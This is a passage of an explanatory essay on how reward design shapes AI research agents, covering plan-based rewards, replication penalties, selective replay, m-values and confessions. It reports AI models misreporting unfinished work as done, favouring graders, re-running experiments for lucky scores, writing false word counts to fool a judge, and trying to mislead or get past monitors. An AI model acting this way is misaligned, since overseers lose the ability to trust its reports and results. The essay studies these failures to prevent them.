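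A reward based on real experiments stops a model from scoring well with invented results, but it can still reduce the model's effort. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the model's ideas converged on two simple types, and its reasoning before each idea became much shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to crash and earn nothing. Effort fell for a similar reason in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where careful laboratories published less. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains and stopped early.

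### Learning to look successful

The April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that commercial models have also learned to satisfy graders at the expense of the work. While using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects, the author found that they often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different design. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had converted the program, it admitted it had not.

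According to the essay, models learn to seek apparent success because of how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. Suppose an AI grader reads a report on a large project but cannot verify every part. A model that attempts the hardest part and visibly fails may score worse than one that skips it without saying so. Over many tasks, training then favours skipping hard parts and staying silent about it. The author thinks the result is more a jumble of habits and motivated reasoning than a deliberate plan.

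Two observations support this explanation. The problems were worst on work that was hard to check, and the models tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail. But work that is hard to check is often also hard to do, and the author acknowledges that limited ability may explain some of the failures. In some cases the models' answers to direct questions count against limited ability, since a model that immediately admits it has not finished can evidently tell. The author also suggests that models follow the tone of what they have already read, so one exaggerated report can lead to more.

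Models may also oversell their work because they imitate human writing, since papers and progress reports often oversell too. If imitation is the main cause, models should oversell before any outcome training. If grading is the main cause, overselling should increase during training, especially on tasks where the grader can verify the least. The essay describes one person's experience with finished products, so it cannot show which is the main cause.

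A study of OpenAI's o3 comes closer, because it followed a model through training. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. In July 2026, Axel Højmark and colleagues gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then observed what the model did when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This supports the grading explanation, though a model can follow a grader's preferences without misleading it. It also suggests that training can both strengthen a model's habits and lead it to anticipate rewards.

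The essay gave a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but predicted that similar ones would persist wherever work is very hard to check. The later *Into the Unknown* experiment, which included newer models, found that half of the papers described uncompleted work as done.

### Whether abler models cheat more

If models cheated mainly because they could not do the work, more capable ones should cheat less. Rogero's survey finds conflicting results. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with tests that contradict the instructions, also found that more capable models cheated more, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, a test of long coding projects, more capable models cheated less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,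 found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the conflict. In another benchmark that Rogero cites, by Kunvar Thaman, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A more capable model may therefore look more honest on a fixed test just because it can solve more of the problems. Companies also change many things besides ability from one model to the next, including how they train against cheating.

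Greater ability would help a model less if it were rewarded for positive results rather than for working code. A more capable model can write a program that passes a difficult but fair test, but no amount of skill can make a false hypothesis true. For a research agent rewarded for positive results, every false hypothesis is a task it cannot honestly complete, like a programming problem with a faulty test. A more capable agent could choose better hypotheses, as careful laboratories do in Stewart and Plotkin's model, but some would still be false.

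### Habits that carry over

None of the human studies in earlier sections followed scientists from one kind of reward to another, so they offer little to compare with the spread of misconduct in models. The indirect evidence suggests that people's bad habits don't spread very far. Hill and Stein found that the same scientist took less care over promising proteins than over others, so carelessness depended at least partly on the reward and was not simply a general habit. In the 2012 survey, most psychologists admitted leaving out outcome measures, but hardly any admitted falsifying data. Unless many were hiding worse conduct, most who adopted the milder practice went no further. This evidence would not have led anyone to predict that rewarding a model for passing rigged tests could make it sabotage safety research.

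Habits can also pass from one model to the next, much as careless methods pass from a laboratory to its successors in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Rogero describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where a reward meant to give models a "Nerdy" personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on some of the resulting answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Researchers can follow a habit through successive models much faster than through generations of scientists.

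None of these experiments compared matched research agents, one rewarded for positive results and the other for sound method, as the first section proposed, and it is unclear whether anybody has published one that did. The main things such an experiment needs already exist, since Gunsilius and colleagues have datasets without true effects and Falck and colleagues have a reward for integrity. Researchers would need to repeat each condition several times, as Jose and Stastny did, because results can differ considerably between runs. They could then give both agents a new kind of task with no reward, to see whether the agent trained to find positive results still searched for one.

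## Rewarding agents for the plan instead of the result

Of the remedies tried in human science, registered reports have the most consistent record, and they work by giving the reward before anyone knows the result. A developer could do the same for a research agent, perhaps more easily than a journal can, because the developer controls both the agent's reward and when the agent first sees the data.

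### A registered report as a reward

The agent first writes a plan $P$, which fixes the question, the data, the specification and what will count as support for the hypothesis. A judge gives the plan a score $S(P)$ between 0 and 1, and only then does the agent get the data. When the agent has finished, a checker compares the plan with the code, the logs and the report. It sets $C$ to 1 if the agent carried out the plan and reported every planned result fairly, and to 0 otherwise. The reward is

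$$R = S(P) \times C.$$

This formula does not include the result, so if a plan for the gum experiment scores 0.8, an agent that follows it earns 0.8 whether the p-value is 0.40 or 0.03. The table compares this reward with a reward of one point for any significant result, over four attempts at the gum question.

| What the agent did | Reported p-value | Reward for significance | Plan-based reward |
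|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a good plan | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Followed a good plan | 0.03 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Filed a good plan, then tried eight specifications and reported the best | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Followed a weak plan | 0.40 | 0 | 0.3 |

Outcome training reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. With the reward for significance, the average is 0.5, so training reinforces the p-hacked attempt as much as the honest positive one and discourages the honest null result. With the plan-based reward, the average is 0.475. Both attempts that followed a good plan score 0.325 above it and are reinforced, while the p-hacked attempt scores 0.475 below it and is discouraged.

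If the checker misses the p-hacking, that attempt earns 0.8, no more than honest work earns. But an agent already in the habit of p-hacking might keep doing it, so the check still matters.

The checker could accidentally base its verdict partly on the result. Chopra and colleagues found that economists rated a study as lower in quality when its result was null, and an AI checker that learned from human reviews might do the same. A developer could test for this by swapping a positive result for a null one in a finished report and seeing whether the verdict changes.

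### What an agent could still game

An agent rewarded for its plans can learn what the judge likes. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of reward. Its developers extracted research goals and marking schemes from published papers, then trained a language model to write plans that scored well. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model that could see the marking scheme. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, but nobody ran the experiments, so this result only measures how good the plans looked to experts. Models trained against AI judges have learned to earn full marks with an empty placeholder or a single sentence, and a judge of plans could have similar weaknesses.

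Agents could also score well by choosing safe questions. A judge that mainly rewards rigour will give full marks to a flawless test of something everybody already knows. Basing some of the score on how much the answer would tell us would partly fix this. In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question provides 1 bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits on average if one of them is 99% likely. The judge would have to estimate those odds, and an agent could mislead it by describing a settled question as open. The score should also fall if the experiment is too small to answer the question. Otherwise agents will have little reason to run large experiments, as in the community that gave null results full credit.

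After its plan is scored, an agent gains nothing by working more carefully than the checker requires. Journals that publish registered reports deal with this problem by agreeing on quality checks in advance. An agent's plan could include a trial run on data with a planted effect, and the agent would get no reward if it failed to find the effect. The developer should base such checks on the frozen plan. In the *Into the Unknown* experiment, one agent wrote its own check from a faulty schedule and therefore approved work it had never done.

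A plan-based reward works when the developer wants to know whether a claim is true. It is less suitable when the developer wants a method that works, because a well-planned failure is then worth much less than a success, and a reward that ignores the difference gives the agent little guidance.

### Anthropic's frozen papers

The nearest working example, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, combines plans fixed in advance with a score for results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct bad behaviour in small language models. They covered ten problems:

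- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Every new method went through the same steps:

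1. The agent wrote a short paper describing the method, with its motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results.
2. The system froze the paper before the agent saw any result. The agent had to post the same text with its score, so it could not invent a new rationale afterwards.
3. One AI monitor searched the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper. It rejected the method if the two differed materially, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work.
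4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it. The evaluator refused any code that the monitors had not approved, and any edit meant the agent needed approval again.

The evaluator used three to five public benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark $b$, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

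$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, and a single benchmark with no improvement would bring the score to zero. The frozen papers limited what the agents could say about a method, but the agents were still working towards a result, because a well-planned method that failed scored nothing.

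The scores rose on all ten problems. For each problem, the operating system blocked the agents' access to one further benchmark, which their instructions never mentioned. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the automated audits, which used conversations of up to five turns. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

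Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The optimizer's curse also inflates the agents' figure, because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

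They also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. These scores cover only the ten problems the agent was trying to fix, so they don't measure overall safety.

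A separate monitor later read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their proposals. Some did more than one of these. Only the lucky re-runs succeeded, and only one of those reached the top three on its leaderboard.

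Freezing the paper does not stop an agent from repeating the experiment until it gets a lucky score, because each run follows the paper exactly. The plan would also have to state the number of runs, and the evaluator would have to average their scores.

The low rate of cheating is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. They expect that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring, pick out its best runs or tailor its methods to the hidden data. The rate also excludes any cheating that the monitors missed. It is also unclear how much the frozen papers contributed. The team tested the system without the forum, the literature survey or internet access, but those tests do not show how the agents would have behaved without the papers.

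A small additional experiment rewarded the plan in a simple way, by letting agents go ahead with a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but in the audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. With one run for each problem, the experiment shows only that a judge of plans can change what agents propose.

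### When the agent can look first

A plan protects against p-hacking only if the agent wrote it before seeing the results. Anthropic's evaluator enforced this order by scoring a method only after its paper was frozen. An agent with free access to the data could try 500 specifications in private and register the best one as its plan. The time stamp would be genuine, but it would not show that the agent chose the plan before seeing the results. A developer can withhold the data until the plan is registered, but this doesn't help if the dataset is famous and the agent's underlying model was trained on papers about it.

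The same problem affects studies that use a language model to measure something, such as whether food diaries show that people are eating less. A researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. Even if the data are new, the researcher can privately try out prompts on the model beforehand.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposed in June 2026 that researchers commit to using a model that does not exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule might name several model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. When a company releases the first qualifying model, the researcher runs the analysis on it.

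To test this, the team used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models. In the other, models judged which day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The later day was lower about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

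With the next model, 17 of the 23 false effects in the review task disappeared (74%), as did 32 of the 44 in the diary task (73%). The team also preregistered a test of their own method, using seven combinations that had each produced a false effect on the latest model at the time. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, and only one of the seven still produced one. A dishonest researcher could do somewhat better by registering the combination that looked most likely to survive, but at least 60% of false effects still disappeared. When the team planted real effects in the diary data, they appeared with the next model about as often as with the original model on a fresh sample.

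The diary result is less impressive than it looks because the 53% threshold is low. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so a carry-over rate of 27% is roughly what chance would produce. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, the level needed for significance in an ordinary one-sided test on 100 pairs. Many of these false effects were probably luck. The procedure does protect against luck, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it protects against a prompt that strongly biases the answer, since a strong bias might also affect the next model.

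Waiting for a better model is not enough. Four of the six models released after the team preregistered still produced a false effect with at least one combination, so a researcher who had not committed to a plan could have searched for it. A dishonest researcher could also register many plans and report only the one that worked, which registries try to prevent by blocking near-duplicates and eventually making entries public. Employees of AI companies may have early access to the next model. The procedure also doesn't help with ordinary datasets, because a new language model doesn't change the gum data.

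A researcher who started on a random day during the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days. That is short for a paper but far too long for a training reward, which may have to score thousands of attempts a day. A developer could get a similar effect by withholding one model from the agent and using that model to run each analysis after the agent has committed to it.

### A register of hypotheses

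A plan is also less useful if readers can't see how many others the agent filed. Bisht and colleagues propose a central, machine-readable register in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before running a simulation or automated lab test. If an agent reported one significant result from 500 registered hypotheses, readers could see the other 499.

Bisht and colleagues also want to use the register to train future models, since published papers contain few failures. They cite a model trained on unpublished failed experiments that chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists. A record of existing hypotheses could also help developers reward variety. In their experiment, they took ten hypotheses for extending a materials science paper, either all from one model or one each from ten models. Using ten models raised the effective number of distinct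 ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

The main difficulty is getting people to use the register, as Bisht and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can withhold the reward for any unregistered experiment within a single company, but someone outside it who wants a particular answer has a strong incentive to turn registration off. Registering only a hypothesis is probably not enough, since registration seemed to help economists only when it included an analysis plan.

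### When a plan is worth demanding

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) models when a decision-maker who relies on a self-interested analyst should require a plan. The analyst always wants a positive decision, while the decision-maker wants a correct one. The analyst can hide results but cannot lie about them. A plan helps if the parties' interests conflict and the decision-maker does not know which results the analyst has. Without a conflict, as when people analyse data for their own use, the analyst has no reason to mislead. If the decision-maker knew which results the analyst had, they could demand all of them and refuse any incomplete report.

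In one example, an analyst may have results from up to ten experimental sites. Each site has a 50% to 90% chance of producing a result, and only the analyst knows which ones did. If the decision-maker applies the usual 5% test to whatever the analyst reports, the analyst will report only the most favorable sites, and a treatment with no effect will pass almost half the time. Requiring results from all ten sites would prevent this, but all ten have results only about 2% of the time, so nearly every effective treatment would fail. With a plan, the analyst declares the available sites before seeing the data, and a treatment fails if any declared site is missing from the report. This brings the false-positive rate back to 5% and detects more real effects than the best rule without a plan.

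A developer can change both conditions for research agents. Rewarding positive results creates the conflict of interest, and rewarding the plan instead removes most of it. A complete log of the agent's work removes the secrecy, because a developer who can see all 500 specifications the agent tried does not need a plan to learn about them. By this reasoning, a plan is most valuable when the developer cannot monitor the agent or when the log is too long for anyone to judge. The assumption that the analyst cannot lie fits agents badly, since they often claim to have done work they never completed. Someone therefore has to check the code as well as the plan.

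The model also suggests designing the reward so that an agent never gains by leaving out a planned result. If one is missing, the checker can assume it was as unfavourable as possible.

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues asked how strict a regulator's test should be. Suppose a company knows its drug is useless, a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs pass. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every good one, and 80% of the good ones passed, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. To deter the company, the regulator must keep the chance of a false positive below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 1% in the second case.

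Agents make this ratio tiny. Miao and colleagues' agents, for example, fitted each statistical model for about 1.7 cents. If a significant result were worth $100 to the user, the threshold for a single test would have to be below 0.00017 instead of 0.05.

A developer can instead deduct points for every test. In the earlier example, where one hypothesis in ten was true, testing a false hypothesis again was worth 0.05 points. Bates and colleagues assume that researchers know whether their product works, but an agent usually does not know whether its hypothesis is true. After one null result, the hypothesis still has a small chance of being true, which raises the value of a second independent test to 0.067 points. Deducting 0.07 points per test would therefore stop the agent after one test, while the first test, worth 0.125 points, would still be worthwhile. This works only if the developer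 counts every test, including those missing from the report.

Agents also decide as they go whether to collect more data, and ordinary significance tests do not allow for this. Bates and colleagues therefore use *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect and that a researcher can build up over several rounds. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) develops this approach for experiments that change along the way.

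### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

A psychologist who admits to having tried eight versions of an analysis will probably be unable to publish the paper. A developer can remove this penalty for honesty by rewarding honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that did its task and then wrote a separate *confession* listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the task, so a model that cheated could keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

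OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't admit doing so in only 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed, so it isn't the share of violations that the model concealed.

In a more demanding test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write a false word count, such as "(12)", after a sentence, and the judge accepted it. False confessions could have fooled the same judge, but the model's confessions became more accurate during training, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

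*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because admitting a trick is easier than defending it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating earns more on the task. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily point to the trick, and the judge can easily confirm it. An honest confession earns more than a lie as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time.

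When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, the trained model was much more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction. It seemed to get worse on one test, which checked whether models deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well. On that test, it often admitted giving wrong answers but not why it had done so. Most of the failures in OpenAI's original study happened because the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

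In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) took a similar approach with agents that act over many steps. They trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool whenever it secretly misbehaved. Across 15 kinds of task not used in training, the share of successful attacks that went undetected fell from 56% to 6%.

None of these experiments involved scientific research, where confessions would probably reveal some faults much better than others. An agent that knowingly skips a requirement, as many did in *Into the Unknown*, could admit it, but one that copies a number from the wrong experiment may not know it made a mistake. P-hacking could also go unreported if the agent considers it good practice, as many psychologists did. It may therefore be better to ask the agent how many specifications it ran than whether it broke any rules.

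Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. If the main reward still depends on significance, training will make the agent p-hack more often, even as the agent gets better at admitting it. A developer could avoid this by basing the research reward on the plan and rewarding the confession separately.

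## Checking agents' results after the fact

A plan-based reward works only if the agent commits to its plan before seeing the data. When that is impossible, or when the user wants the agent to explore freely, a developer can still check the finished result. In human science, replication exposes unreliable findings but deters few people from publishing them, because researchers try to replicate so few papers. Agents' experiments are often easy to repeat, so a developer could check far more of them and base the reward on the outcome.

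### What a failed replication must cost

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for each positive result, replicates a random share $r$ of those results, and deducts $c$ points whenever a replication fails. At the usual 5% threshold, a replication of a false result fails 95% of the time. A false positive therefore earns on average

$$1 - 0.95\,rc,$$

so it pays unless $0.95rc$ exceeds 1. If the developer replicates one result in ten, the penalty must be more than about 10.5 points.

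Honest agents also incur this penalty sometimes, because a replication with 80% power misses a true effect 20% of the time. With $r$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 10.5, an agent that reports a true result loses an average of 0.21 points to the penalty and keeps 0.79.

| Share of results replicated | Smallest penalty that deters false results | Chance that a true result incurs it | Average earned by a true result |
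|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 10% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 20% | 0.79 |

Replicating more often doesn't change an agent's average reward, but it makes losses small and frequent instead of large and rare. When replication takes few resources, using larger samples helps an honest agent more than replicating more often. At 99% power, the average loss on a true result falls from 0.21 points to 0.01. If an effect is so small that a replication would detect it only half the time, a true result earns 0.47 points on average, so this reward pushes agents towards large, obvious effects.

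The penalty has to be slightly higher if the agent does not know which of its results are true. In the earlier example, where one hypothesis in ten was true, an agent that searched through up to ten tests also found some true effects that a single test would have missed. Searching therefore stops benefiting the agent at a penalty of about 11 points instead of 10.5.

Rare penalties can also fail because some versions of outcome training divide each attempt's advantage (its score minus the group average) by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Imagine eight attempts at a false hypothesis, four reporting a p-hacked result and four an honest null. If the developer replicates one result in ten, all four false reports go unchecked about two-thirds of the time, and each then has an advantage of +1. When a replication exposes one of them, even an enormous penalty gives that attempt an advantage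 of only about −2.6, and the other three still have slightly positive advantages. Over many groups, training favours p-hacking however large the penalty is. The developer would have to replicate more results or leave out the division.

A developer who can replicate every result might drop the penalty and award the point only after a successful replication. This would remove most of the false findings. In the same example, 82% of the results that earned a point would be true even if the agent searched, compared with 22% without replication. But the agent would still earn more by searching than by stopping (0.098 points per hypothesis against 0.066), mainly because searching finds more of the true effects, so the reward would not teach it to stop p-hacking.

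### Replaying the agent

Replication usually needs new data, but *selective replay*, which Gunsilius and colleagues proposed in November 2026, needs only the original data and the agent. It turns the test described earlier, in which fresh copies of an agent analyse random subsamples of the data, into a correction for the p-value. A subsample is favourable if running the agent's finished code on it gives a p-value no larger than $p$, the one the agent originally reported. The copies' files don't reveal that this is a replay, and each copy commits to its own analysis before judging whether that analysis tests the same hypothesis with the same statistical model as the original. The researcher records the share of copies that made the original choice on favourable subsamples ($a_1$) and on unfavourable ones ($a_0$).

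The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent makes the same choice equally often in both groups, the correction doesn't change the p-value. If it makes that choice only when the result looks good, $a_0$ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1. In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.012. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value to about 0.03. The agent's choice of analysis therefore depended on the result, but the result is still statistically significant after the correction.

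An ordinary 5% test has its stated error rate only if the analyst chose the test without looking at the results. Selective replay restores a similar guarantee. If the effect does not exist, the corrected p-value falls below 0.05 in no more than about 5% of the cases where the agent would choose this analysis. The guarantee holds for large samples and requires the agent to choose analyses in a similar way on the subsamples and the full data.

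The method removed most false positives in simulations. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets with no real effects, and after correction 5.1% remained significant. On data from three published studies, with the treatment shuffled or invented so that it could have no effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also removes some real findings. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a modest true effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, and the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%.

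The agents' own adjustments for multiple tests did not make their results valid and were also erratic. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas selective replay raised it to 0.053. On different subsamples of the same data, the agent counted from 6 to 194 tests.

Selective replay would be expensive as a training reward and is better suited to an occasional audit. The 5.1% figure took 640 replays for each dataset, which would cost about $1,075 at the price of the agent runs in the persona experiment. The method also needs the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 simulated cases, no copy repeated the original choice, so there was no corrected value and the test counted the result as not significant.

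The assumption that fits research agents worst is what Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent", which requires that the code work and that the agent describe its analysis accurately. Many of the agents in *Into the Unknown* failed to describe their analyses accurately. An agent trained to get low corrected p-values could also learn to claim matches in the unfavourable group, since those lower the corrected value. A separate model should therefore judge the matches, as one did for the minimum-wage data. The correction covers only the agent's selection, so if a user keeps rewriting the instructions until the answer looks right, replaying the final version will not reveal the earlier attempts.

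### Comparing a result with other analyses

The m-value, which Miao and colleagues introduced alongside their persona experiment, measures something different. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often other data would give a result this extreme. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often other acceptable analyses would. If $t$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

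$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t),\ \Pr(T \ge t)\}.$$

A value below 0.05 puts the result among the most extreme 5% of analyses, counting both ends.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution with a procedure called *Agentic Bootstrap*. For the immigration question, they added 20 agents with no assigned belief to the 40 in the persona experiment and pooled everything the agents had tried, which gave the 4,392 reviewed specifications mentioned earlier. To find the m-value of a reported result, they count how many of these specifications give a result at least as extreme in the same direction, divide by 4,392 and double the answer. The collection cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question.

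They then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the 42 human teams had reported. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. One anti-immigration analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03.

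Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human specifications used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some human results may look extreme only because the agents' collection was too narrow. Each team reported about 21 specifications on average, so a few teams with unusual methods could have contributed many of the extreme results. An unusual analysis may also be the best one, if most analysts share a bad habit.

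The m-value depends heavily on which analyses are in the collection. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 analyses are at least as negative as a reported result, which gives an m-value of 0.04. If somebody adds 100 analyses by agents with an extreme anti-immigration belief, and 60 of them are at least that negative, the m-value rises to about 0.15, although neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and say researchers should fix and report the procedure. Switching to Codex with GPT-5.4 made little difference in their case, since the two collections agreed on 93% of the human results that fell below 0.05.

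Newer models may need a different procedure, because assigning them different beliefs no longer seems to produce different analyses. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment, opposing beliefs again produced opposing results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. This also weakens the earlier evidence that a stated belief is enough to steer a long analysis, though GPT-6-Luna did select results freely when the instructions asked for a compelling finding.

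A result can also have an ordinary m-value and still be a product of selection. GPT-6-Luna's immigration analysis, which selective replay had flagged, had an m-value of 0.23. An agent rewarded for high m-values would learn to report whatever most analyses find, whether or not it is true. The m-value is more useful for deciding which results to examine more closely.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

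If many rewards are to depend partly on replications, someone or something has to run them. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues described Faraday, an agent they trained by reinforcement learning to replicate published papers. They built 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper, one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor, and has to rerun the experiment and draw the missing figure. If the original experiment was too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

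Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, directs a much larger coding agent that runs on GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on 242 machine-learning tasks and held out 68 AI-for-science tasks for testing. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a marking scheme for each task without seeing the missing figure. The judge, which ran on GPT-5.5, could rerun the agent's code. It scored the three qualities listed in the first section (a matching figure, a faithful experiment and integrity), as well as support for the paper's claim and experimental effort. The reward was the average of the five scores.

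According to this judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average test score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The gains came from deeper experiments, closer figures and better support for the claims. On integrity, it only matched Claude. In one task, when a neural network failed to learn precise timing, the coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network towards the answer and then picked a saved version that showed the desired result, which is close to p-hacking.

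The same judge produced both the training reward and these comparisons, so Faraday may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. Human experts provide some independent support, ranking Faraday first of the three in 29 of 41 comparisons. But Falck and colleagues chose cases in which the judge had put Faraday well ahead, so the result cannot show whether people would prefer Faraday on a typical task. On a separate set of tasks, the judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, though the experts' correlation with one another was also low, at 0.30.

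If the reward for replication depends on agreeing with the paper, an honest agent can lose credit when the published claim is false. Its figure will not match the paper's, and its evidence will not support the claim. Those two criteria are worth up to 0.4 of the total score, so an agent has a reason to adjust the experiment until the expected result appears. The paper describes that result, and if the paper is famous, the agent may even remember the figure. The marking schemes reduce this problem by giving credit to agents that honestly report a mismatch.

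Some agents seem to aim for the published answer. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly revise the instructions for GPT-5.5, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final instructions included several warnings not to choose seeds, data or stopping points after seeing the results, and not to tune a simplified experiment until it matched the paper. These warnings suggest that GPT-5.5 had done these things in earlier attempts, and adding them barely raised the score.

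Falck and colleagues think they have largely avoided the problem of false claims so far by choosing respected, highly cited papers. They say a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result does not replicate, and agents that report this honestly. One of their experiments could help test whether agents game their scores by supporting false claims. They rewrote ten papers to make a different claim, usually the reverse of the original, and changed the target figures to match. Faraday scored better than GPT-5.5 on nearly all of these and ten other altered tasks, which the team treats as a sign that Faraday can handle new research. But many of the reversed claims are probably false, so a high score could also mean that an agent had produced evidence for a false claim because the task required it. Somebody would need to check how often each agent "confirmed" a claim known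 to be false.

### Replicating social science

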